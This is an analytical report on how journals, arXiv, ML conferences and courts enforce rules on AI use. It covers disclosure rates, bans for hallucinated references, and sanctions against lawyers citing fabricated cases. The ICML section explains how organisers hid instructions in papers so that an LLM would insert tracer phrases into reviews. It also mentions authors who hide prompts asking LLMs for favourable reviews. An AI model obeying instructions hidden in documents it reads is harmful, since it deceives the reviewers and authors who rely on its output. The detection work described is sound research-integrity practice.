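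To estimate AI use, they looked at the adjectives in abstracts. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "pivotal" and "intricate". The method treats a month's abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text and finds the AI share, α, that best explains how often each adjective appears. For a single adjective the relation is:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human authors use "pivotal" in 1 abstract per 1,000 and chatbots use it in 20 per 1,000. If the word appears in 5 of every 1,000 abstracts, α is (5 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 21%. This estimate is useful for a batch of 100,000 abstracts because random variation in a few hundred uses is fairly small.

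The same numbers are nearly useless for judging one abstract. About 500 of the 100,000 abstracts contain "pivotal", and humans wrote 79 of them. An editor who rejected all 500 would wrongly reject those 79 and miss more than 20,000 AI-written abstracts that lack the word. He and Bu's method pools many adjectives, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. They warn that it can misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text. These writing habits probably don't explain the rise after 2022, since the same fields and countries were publishing before ChatGPT, but they would make it unfair to penalise an individual author on this evidence.

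The estimate correlated strongly over time with two other measures, a count of 110 typical AI words (0.94) and a comparison with word frequencies in 2021 and 2022 (0.98). Both also rely on vocabulary, so they share some weaknesses with the main method. The estimate agreed less closely with a commercial detector, ZeroGPT (0.66), but He and Bu ran the detector on only 30 abstracts a month.

AI's share of the text rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy. It rose fastest in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language, and in journals that publish mostly open-access papers. He and Bu found no significant difference in the share's monthly growth rate between journals with a policy and those without (p = 0.72). They also found none when they compared journals within fields, groups of countries or types of journal.

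### Whether the policies failed

He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI use between journals with and without a policy, but this is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The test statistic implies that they had only about 30 monthly growth rates for each group, and those rates vary widely. The average was 0.042 for journals with a policy and 0.059 for journals without, on a logarithmic scale. Compounded over 30 months, these averages would multiply AI's share by about 3.5 and 5.9 respectively. That gap may be mostly noise, since the starting shares were tiny and the two curves in the paper's chart are nearly parallel. But if a gap that large is not statistically significant, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

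He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that wrote its first AI rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy for the whole study. Review takes months, so many papers published in early 2025 were written under older rules or none. He and Bu acknowledge this and write that their results "do not necessarily imply that the policies are ineffective".

Journals that adopt AI policies probably differ from those that don't. Editors who receive a lot of chatbot prose have the most reason to write a rule. If AI use would have grown fastest at their journals anyway, a policy that slowed it could appear to have no effect. Careful editors may also attract careful authors, which would make policies look more effective than they are. Comparing growth in AI use instead of its level accounts for differences between journals that stay constant over time, but not for differences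 in how fast AI use was already growing. One journal's rule can also affect papers in another, because authors often finish a paper before choosing a journal and send it elsewhere if it is rejected. A better study would use adoption dates to compare each journal before and after its rule with journals that had not yet adopted one. It could start with the nearly 800 journals that changed their policies during 2025.

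A more basic objection is that disclosure rules were never meant to reduce AI use. According to He and Bu, 96.8% of journals allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. If every author at those journals used AI freely and disclosed it, the journals would have perfect compliance and the same growth in AI text that the study found. Physics World therefore goes too far in taking the similar growth in both groups as a sign that authors ignore disclosure requirements. He and Bu partly accept this objection in their discussion, writing that preventing AI use is neither practical nor necessary and that the rules may instead regulate it.

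The method also can't measure quality. A chatbot may use the same adjectives whether it polishes a sound paper or invents a worthless one, and a paper whose prose shows no sign of AI can still contain a fabricated citation. He and Bu can't distinguish light polishing, which many journals allow, from whole passages of generated text, which some of them forbid.

### How few authors disclose

The number of disclosures is the better evidence on disclosure rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, first with keywords and then with an LLM that separated statements about writing from descriptions of AI as a research method. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, contained a disclosure that AI had been used to help write them. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

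They also report that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) printed this ratio alongside the 0.1% disclosure rate. Together, the two figures imply that about 4% of papers showed signs of AI use. That looks far too low compared with an analysis He and Bu cite, which found signs of LLM text in about 14% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

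The two numbers cover different periods. The ratio of 40 to one is only for the first quarter of 2025, when 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use. This gives an AI share of about 17%, which fits the biomedical figure quite well. The ratio for the whole period since 2023 must be higher. If AI's average share was 10%, for example, the ratio would be about 100 to one.

Even the ratio for early 2025 is rough. He and Bu had only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so fewer than 20 papers account for the 0.43%. Sampling error alone could put the true ratio anywhere between about 25 to one and 70 to one. The AI share is also an estimate for a body of text, not a count of papers. A share of 17% might mean that AI wrote one abstract in six, or that it reworded parts of many more. Some journals also take disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, so a search of published papers would miss them.

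Other counts found more disclosure, though still not much. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals disclosed AI use, while 50% to 76% of researchers in surveys said they used it. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) describes a review of 80 recent papers from journals with disclosure policies, of which 14 (17.5%) had a disclosure. The sample was small and deliberately weighted towards papers where AI use seemed likely, so this rate is not an estimate for journals in general. Eight of the 14 statements were vague acknowledgements, five described the use in more detail, and only one recorded enough for a reader to partly reconstruct what the AI had done.

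It is still unclear whether policies increase disclosure. Times Higher Education reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy, but He and Bu's significance tests concern the growth of AI use, not disclosure rates. They did find that two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so this does not suggest that the policies helped, although the sample was not an even selection of journals.

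### Why authors stay silent

Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI and often asks them why they don't disclose it. The main reason he hears is fear, because a paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. He and Bu also suggest that authors fear for their reputations. Staiman argues that authors with the least influence have the most reason to keep quiet, and says his own company gets a growing number of requests to remove the signs of AI from texts. He has a commercial interest in AI-assisted writing, and researchers who attend such courses may not be typical, but his account of why an honest author would stay silent is plausible.

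Others attribute undisclosed AI use more to vague rules. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. One researcher Staiman met had his own rule of disclosing AI use only for tasks he couldn't have done himself. Some authors may not know they are using AI, since ordinary office software now has it built in. Full disclosure is also burdensome. The declaration by He and Bu, which lists the models they used for each part of the analysis and for polishing the text, runs to several paragraphs.

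Glynn has little sympathy with authors who do know the rule. The researchers He and Bu described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach", and Glynn, who compares it to hiding a conflict of interest, replied, "I would describe it as a lie." His comparison works for an author who had a chatbot draft whole sections and ticked a box denying it, but less well for someone who fixed their grammar with AI under a policy that doesn't mention grammar. The available estimates cannot show how many undisclosed cases are of each kind. Undeclared AI use is also harder to uncover, because a journalist can often find a conflict of interest in payment or employment records, but there is usually no public record of what an author typed into a chatbot.

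Staiman's last reason is that the policies "lack teeth", because authors know that publishers rarely check. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* develops this into the idea of "paper compliance", in which a short formula such as "AI tools were used for language editing" satisfies the journal but gives no one anything to verify. King and Lenox found something similar in the chemical industry, where firms could adopt a code on paper at little cost. By the definitions used here, a disclosure rule is a declaration if the journal has no way to find a breach, even if the wording is mandatory and the publisher threatens to treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

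The remedy depends on why authors don't disclose their AI use. If they are mostly afraid, a journal could promise that disclosure won't affect the review, and Staiman wants publishers to state clearly whether it will. If the rules confuse them, clearer thresholds should help. If they stay silent because nobody checks, neither remedy will do much. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to separate these causes, such as randomly giving authors at the same journal different disclosure forms. Staiman also advises publishers against buying AI-text detectors, which he considers unreliable and a signal that AI help is forbidden when most journals allow it. Organisers of the machine learning conference ICML could catch reviewers more easily only because they had planted a trace.

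### Penalties for fabricated references

Fabricated references are much easier for journals and repositories to check for, as they are for courts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which are large online collections of research papers. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They were more common in papers whose prose showed signs of AI and in papers by small teams of early-career authors. Journals and repository moderators caught only a fraction.

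The clearest penalty comes from arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. His examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, authors would have to get their work accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some suspended authors will have to meet this condition, and that it typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

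This is a verification rule, and arXiv presents it as stricter enforcement of its existing content standards. arXiv also requires authors to disclose AI use, but its heaviest penalty is for careless use, which leaves evidence in the paper. An algorithm flags suspect submissions, and readers can report papers it misses. All co-authors normally share responsibility, so they have good reason to check each other's references. arXiv makes exceptions for people listed without their consent and for collaborations of thousands, which it trusts to identify and punish the member responsible.

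Researchers on scientific integrity have mixed views of the ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that she welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, the businesses that sell authorship of low-quality papers. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that it can work at scale. The audit suggests that thousands of arXiv papers a year will contain hallucinated references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, he argues, the rest will have little reason to change. His objection concerns money and staff, not the wording of the rule or arXiv's power over authors.

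Public evidence of enforcement is scarce. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying a Nature report, wrote that arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but gave no number. Gault (2026) describes the May step only as an announcement that arXiv would ban people. arXiv has probably banned some people, which would make this an enforced rule, but there is no public count to compare with the thousands of likely offenders.

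Results from journals are scarcer still. Journals can reject a manuscript or retract a published paper over false references, and Glynn wants them to retract faster when the misuse of AI is clear. Retractions are public, so they should in principle be easier to count than arXiv's bans, but each one applies to only one paper.

Meanwhile, arXiv has relied increasingly on measures that don't require proof of AI use. Gault lists the main steps.

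| Date | Measure | What arXiv has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Stops taking computer science review articles and position papers that lack peer review | The type of paper |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Who the author is |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for unchecked AI output | That the authors did not check what the AI wrote |
| October 2026 | Two submissions per author a month, and no more than three active at once | How many papers the author has sent |

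The October cap is the bluntest of these measures and the easiest to apply. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to 澎湃新闻, nearly 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 papers were waiting in October. The cap also restricts productive researchers who have done nothing wrong. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can avoid it by taking turns to submit.

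arXiv received about 42,000 papers in the cap's first month, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown much faster before that, from roughly 30,000 a month in the spring and early summer. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

arXiv moderation still relies heavily on trust in established authors. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurðsson says these authors' papers usually pass unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. arXiv is testing LLMs as moderators, but Dietterich says they are still a long way from use.

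## A conference that tested its own ban on AI-written reviews

arXiv's moderators look for careless AI use in papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) looked for AI use in the reviews of its papers, which is harder, because a review is short and often contains no references that anyone could check.

In peer review, researchers from the same field read a submitted paper, score it and advise on whether to publish it. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and one of these, ICML 2026, used nearly 18,000 reviewers for more than 24,000 papers. It recruits many of them through reciprocal reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that every paper must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and that anyone who submits four or more papers must serve in some role. The organisers may reject all the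 papers of a reviewer who fails in their duties.

ICML cannot fine anyone or revoke a licence, but this arrangement gives it power over its reviewers because most of them are waiting for its decision on their own work. In a survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study carried out with the organisers, 72% of the responding reviewers were also authors.

### Two policies

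ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, write that some senior researchers called such bans unrealistic, while others warned that reviewers who delegate their work to LLMs destroy authors' trust. The organisers surveyed past reviewers and received 74 responses, so the figures are rough. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Answering as authors, about half wanted reviews without LLMs. Because of these results, the organisers decided to offer two policies.

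ICML's Policy A bans LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B lets reviewers put a paper into an LLM that does not train on it, and use the LLM to understand difficult concepts, look for related work and polish the text of their review. They may not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

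Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors stated whether their papers required Policy A. Anyone who required it for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. The rules allowed the organisers to assign Policy A to reviewers who preferred Policy B, but Agarwal and colleagues report that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable. ICML told each reviewer which policy applied and repeated this on every paper. About 63% of reviewers worked under Policy A.

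A reviewer who broke the ban therefore had little basis for claiming ignorance or unfairness. The choice was not completely free, since authors who wanted reviews done without LLMs had to review without them too. But few bar authorities' or journals' rules ask for this kind of individual agreement.

### How the organisers detected LLM use

ICML adapted a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. The method had five steps:

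1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF file, invisible to a human reader, that told an LLM to include both phrases in the review.
4. They automatically searched the reviews for the phrases.
5. A person checked every flagged review for innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

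The number of different pairs that one can draw from 170,000 phrases is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

The chance of drawing any given pair is therefore about 1 in 14.4 billion, which is why the organisers describe it as smaller than one in ten billion. The chance of a false accusation is different, because a human reviewer might use several of the phrases by accident, and each of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews was a chance for a mistake.

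Rao and colleagues deal with both problems by adding up the chances. Suppose that a human-written review happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. Eight phrases form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so the chance that the organisers drew one of these pairs for that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion. If all 53,000 reviews were like this one, the chance of falsely flagging even one of them would be at most

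53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

The number of phrases, eight, is invented, but the result matches the family-wise error rate that Agarwal and colleagues give for ICML, which is 0.0001 for all Policy A reviews together. If 10,000 conferences of this size ran the test on entirely honest reviewers, about one would falsely accuse somebody by chance. The sum is an upper limit whether or not reviewers of the same paper share a pair of phrases.

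This calculation does not depend on how people write, because the only randomness is in the organisers' draw. Software that judges style lacks this advantage. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human text, it would flag about 530 of 53,000 human-written reviews, and a reviewer whose natural prose resembled a chatbot's would be at risk every time.

The figure of 0.0001 covers only coincidences, so the human check has to catch other errors. When a review is flagged, Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing it, which is less than the phrase "AI-written review" suggests. They make no judgement about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

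### What the test found

The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. They removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews and deleted their other reviews too. ICML also rejected 497 papers because their designated reciprocal reviewers, 398 people in all, had been flagged. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so they lost only their reviews or their place as reviewers. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers and accepted responsibility, which is further evidence that the test worked as intended.

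ICML also collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask, so the next place a researcher submits could learn of a past violation.

The organisers described the 795 flagged reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes some 34,000 written under Policy B by reviewers who had never agreed to avoid LLMs. Among Policy A reviews, the share was 1.5%. The share of reviewers is higher still, because most of those flagged broke the rule in only some of their reviews. If 63% of nearly 18,000 reviewers worked under Policy A, about 4.5% of those roughly 11,300 people had at least one flagged review.

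Even this is a minimum. In the organisers' trials before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The test was also designed to catch reviewers who used an LLM to write review text. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem also broke Policy A, but would probably have gone undetected.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an anonymous survey from July 2026 in which 165 of 732 reviewers under Policy A (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. ICML had excluded the people it caught, so the test had missed all 165. If the same share of all undetected reviewers under Policy A used an LLM, the test would have missed about 2,400 violators and caught roughly one in six. This estimate is rough because fewer than one reviewer in ten answered the survey. Reviewers with awards for good work were also overrepresented,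 although adjusting for this barely changed the result.

In the same study, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, classed only 52% of the sampled reviews of Policy A papers as human-written. The rest included mixed text, some of which may be due to a permitted grammar checker. This result is too uncertain to show how many reviewers cheated, but it is hard to reconcile with a violation rate of 1.5%.

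### Whether the ban changed anything

The two policies allowed a better test of the rule than any of the journal studies. Some reviewers had said they would accept either policy, and ICML randomly assigned 1,008 of them to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. Among the two groups' reviews of the same papers, Pangram classed 48% of those under Policy A as human-written, against 35% under Policy B. Because the assignment was random, the ban very probably caused this difference of 13 percentage points, but it came nowhere near ending AI use.

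The result does not show how much the rejections added to the deterrent effect of the written policy. Reviewers knew from the policy that ICML could reject their papers, but ICML did so only after they had submitted their reviews. A fair test of deterrence would need to examine how the same researchers behave at a later conference.

Policy B was even harder to enforce, since it allowed an LLM to read the paper but banned certain questions about it. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under this policy admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for possible criticisms or drafting part of the review. The hidden phrases appeared in 2.9% of Policy B reviews, and ICML penalised nobody for that. An LLM polishing a review with access to the paper might well insert them, so the phrases could not distinguish permitted from forbidden use. The organisers had conceded in advance that they could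 not realistically enforce some parts of Policy B, including the requirement to use LLMs that protect privacy.

Papers fared almost the same under both policies. The study took the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B and randomly moved 10% of them to Policy A. Of the moved papers, 73.0% were rejected or withdrawn, compared with 73.5% of those that stayed under Policy B. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. Because many reviewers broke the policies, the study does not show what a conference without any LLM use would look like. Still, it weakens the argument that a ban is needed to protect decisions on papers. Consent is a better argument for a ban, since about half of the authors surveyed wanted people to review their work without an LLM.

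### Objections to the method

Some researchers object to setting traps for volunteer reviewers. The debate grew in 2026 when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine-learning conference, placed hidden prompts in submitted papers. NeurIPS bars reviewers from sharing submissions with LLMs that it has not approved. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, complains of a "trap that presumes bad faith". He had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. Authors sometimes hide instructions that ask an LLM for a good review, which both ICML and ICLR forbid. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who notice its prompts not to penalise the paper.

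The organisers reply partly that their purpose is different. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from ICML 2025, which called hidden prompts misconduct if they sought a favourable review but acceptable if they were meant to detect LLM use. Shah, who has an obvious stake in the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of AI-generated reviews. ICML's version was also less secret than its critics imply, because the technique was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, according to Agarwal and colleagues. People who had agreed to a ban have little reason to object to being checked, though the concern about innocent authors is fair.

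The penalty is harder to defend. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, and one author's conduct as a reviewer was enough to get the whole paper rejected. When it announced its 2026 rules, ICML warned that abuse of peer review could lead to the rejection of a group leader's papers even if the leader knew nothing about it, and urged leaders to supervise their co-authors closely. Holding co-authors responsible makes sense for a paper full of AI-generated nonsense, because they can read the paper, but much less sense for a review of somebody else's paper, which the reviewer has to keep confidential.

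The organisers' stronger defence is reciprocity. The conference reviews a paper only if its nominated author reviews properly, and the authors choose whom to nominate. ICML also seems to have used less than its full powers. Its ethics rules allow it to reject every paper a careless reviewer has written, whereas the organisers describe rejecting the papers for which that person was the reciprocal reviewer. Still, one flagged review was enough for a paper to be rejected, while a reviewer had to use an LLM in more than half of their reviews to be removed as a reviewer. The lasting communities Ostrom studied, by contrast, usually started with small penalties for a first offence.

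The method may also not work for long. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it is not difficult to get around, and several survey respondents called it "already obsolete". Shah still considers it "viable and feasible", and NeurIPS adopted it after ICML's results. Some respondents would have conferences judge only the quality of reviews. Others proposed that conferences supply an LLM that logs how reviewers use it, which would provide a record to inspect without a hidden prompt. Many respondents said they used LLMs improperly because they had too many papers to review in too little time, and neither change would relieve that pressure.

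### ICLR's approach

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed authors and reviewers to use LLMs, but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for false claims, no matter who or what wrote them. A reviewer who put a confidential paper into an unsuitable LLM could also have their own submissions rejected. ICLR based the disclosure and responsibility rules on its existing code of ethics, much as Colorado's supreme court relied on lawyers' existing duties.

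| | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for reviewers | No LLM, or limited use, depending on the policy | LLM use allowed with disclosure; reviewer answers for the content |
| How organisers looked for breaches | Hidden phrases | AI-text detectors and a reference checker |
| What they needed to act | Both phrases and a human check | A false reference in a paper, or a poor review |
| Published result | 506 reviewers flagged, 497 papers rejected | 779 papers rejected for all violations; no count of reviewers penalised |

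ICLR had more direct success with papers. ICLR (2026) reports that its software extracted the references from all submissions and compared them with bibliographic databases and a web search. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore checked each flagged reference, and the conference's leaders checked it again. At least three people examined every flagged paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed fake references and let authors appeal. These papers are among the 779 rejections, about 4% of 19,525 submissions, but ICLR did not say how many of the 779 had fake references.

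The outcome for reviews is much less clear. ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could consider this when judging whether a review was poor. ICLR said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews from future conferences, which penalizes bad work rather than failure to disclose LLM use. In November 2025 ICLR had threatened to reject careless reviewers' own papers and promised a transparent account of irresponsible reviewers. Its retrospective the following March gave no count of such rejections or of irresponsible reviewers.

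Pangram's developers estimated that 21% of the reviews, or about 16,000, were fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The developers sell the detector, and some of these reviewers may have disclosed their AI use as the rules required. ICLR's enforcement also depended on area chairs in a year when a data leak exposed reviewers' identities. The conference reset the scores, assigned new area chairs to every paper and gave them substantially more time for the extra work.

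ICLR also asked authors to report reviews with false claims or invented references. Plagiarism Today points out that authors have little reason to do so when the review is favourable. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which AI-assisted reviews often gave higher scores than human-written ones. Authors who receive generous reviews from a chatbot are best placed to notice them but probably the least likely to report them.

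## Sanctions and discipline against lawyers

The record of AI misuse is much fuller for lawyers than for physicians, clergy or peer reviewers. Lawyers have a strong reason to expose invented cases in an opponent's brief, because doing so can win a motion or end the litigation, while a researcher who gets a generous review from a chatbot has little reason to complain. Judges also explain many of their penalties in public decisions.

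### What the main database counts

The fullest list of these cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions from courts and tribunals around the world that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the judge found or implied that a party relied on invented material. He leaves out allegations, apart from a few that he decides individually. Fabricated citations are the most common problem, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), but false quotations and misdescribed precedents are also frequent.

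Charlotin's database cannot include fabricated citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not write about. It covers only invented content, so it also has no data on lawyers who typed a client's secrets into a chatbot.

On 17 May 2026 the database's page gave a total of 1,455 cases. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to US legal data. Vaquill also downloaded the underlying file. It counted 885 US decisions about people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. One of the 587 has no date, and the others fall into these years:

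| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 17 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | 39 |

These are a vendor's figures, but other counts make them plausible. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counts 114 such decisions in the database up to early October 2025, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited a figure of 239 in February 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026, editors at the two main American legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, had labelled 889 and 797 of these decisions respectively, while Charlotin had 1,058 from the United States.

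Most of these decisions did not end in a heavy penalty. Charlotin's file lists a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer decisions and a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000. Some decisions may have both, so at least 313 (53%) have neither. Some of those lawyers still lost a brief or had to attend training. Others received only a warning, or an order to explain themselves that may have led to a penalty later.

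### From a court's sanction to a lawyer's licence

A court can sanction a lawyer for a document in the case before it, for example by fining the lawyer, striking the document or dismissing the claim. The lawyer can normally keep practising. Discipline affecting the lawyer's licence is a separate proceeding before a licensing authority. A court can also temporarily bar a lawyer from appearing before it.

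In a Nebraska divorce case, the husband appealed and his lawyer filed a brief on 31 July 2025. On 26 August the wife's lawyer asked the court to strike it, listing citations that were false or did not support the argument. The appeal judges had also become suspicious, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). The husband's lawyer denied using AI. He said he had copied carelessly from Westlaw, and later said he had filed the wrong draft after his laptop screen cracked on a trip.

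The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, decided on 20 March 2026, lists false or mismatched citations, quotations or holdings for 20 authorities in a lawyer's brief, and labels four of those authorities fictitious cases. The brief also misquoted a statute and two court rules. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) gave a much higher figure of 57 errors in 63 citations. Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026) attributes that count to the opposing lawyer, as reported by local television, and the court made no such finding.

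In fairness to the husband, the court first checked the divorce decree for obvious errors and found none. It then struck the brief, dismissed the appeal, and referred his lawyer to the state's Counsel for Discipline. It did not decide whether AI had written the brief, because existing conduct and court rules were enough and its analysis would be the same either way.

Those rules left the lawyer one possible defence. Nebraska forbids lawyers to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court, and someone who trusts a chatbot does not know that a case it cites is fake. The judges closed this gap by agreeing with other courts that a lawyer who fails to check a brief adequately meets the "knowingly" test. They added that he had not tried to correct the brief until the wife's lawyer exposed it. Abbott and colleagues expected a general duty to become effective in this way, through a tribunal with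 the authority to interpret it.

In April the chief justice suspended the lawyer until further notice, according to local television reports that Vaquill relays. Two days earlier the lawyer had filed an affidavit opposing a suspension, in which he admitted for the first time that he had used AI. The suspension was temporary, pending a full investigation and a hearing, after which a referee would recommend how long it should last. It came less than nine months after the brief.

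An Ohio case took longer and ended in a harsher penalty. In 2025 the City of Cleveland told a federal court that an opposing lawyer's brief cited four cases that did not exist. The judge asked for copies, and the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The court ordered her to pay $7,500 and to send its order to the local bar association. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

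The fake cases were only part of the reason. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, and a couple whose roofing dispute she had neglected had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The case is therefore poor evidence of the penalty a lawyer in Ohio would face for fabricated citations alone. It does illustrate a weakness of fines, because she had agreed to pay the federal court $250 a month and had paid nothing by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

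Colorado and Minnesota give a better idea of the usual range of penalties when fake cases are the main charge. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served, after he cited fake cases from ChatGPT and then falsely blamed a legal intern. A Minnesota lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases agreed to a 30-day suspension, which was still pending in October 2026.

In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court admonished a county prosecutor and barred her from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). She had filed a brief citing nonexistent cases to oppose a new trial for a woman convicted of murder, and the trial court relied on that brief when it refused the request. On appeal, she again cited cases that did not fit her argument. The supreme court also cancelled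 the trial court's order and sent the case back.

### Who found the errors and which rules applied

ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use in court* reports that the justices in Georgia raised the errors themselves at oral argument. In most of the cases below, an opposing lawyer noticed the errors first.

| Case | Who exposed the error | Basis for the penalty | Penalty |
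|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (federal court, New York, 2023) | Opposing lawyers | Federal Rule 11 or the court's inherent authority | $5,000, and letters to the client and the judges falsely named |
| Gauthier v. Goodyear (federal court, Texas, 2024) | Opposing lawyers | Federal Rule 11 | $2,000 and training |
| Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission (Oregon appeals court, 2026) | Opposing lawyers | Oregon's counterpart of Rule 11 | $10,000 |
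| Prososki v. Regan (Nebraska, 2026) | Opposing lawyer | Conduct rules on honesty to courts, competence, diligence, frivolous claims and dishonesty; inherent authority | Brief struck, appeal dismissed, referral, temporary suspension |
| Georgia murder appeal (2026) | The state supreme court | The court's authority over who appears before it | Admonishment, six-month bar |
| Cleveland lawsuit (federal court, then Ohio Supreme Court, 2025–2026) | Opposing lawyers | Rules against frivolous filings; conduct rules on unsupported claims and disobeying a court | $7,500, then indefinite suspension |

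Federal Rule 11 makes the person who signs a court paper responsible for it. By signing, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the paper's legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A fake case is not existing law, so the rule covers fabricated citations even though it doesn't mention AI.

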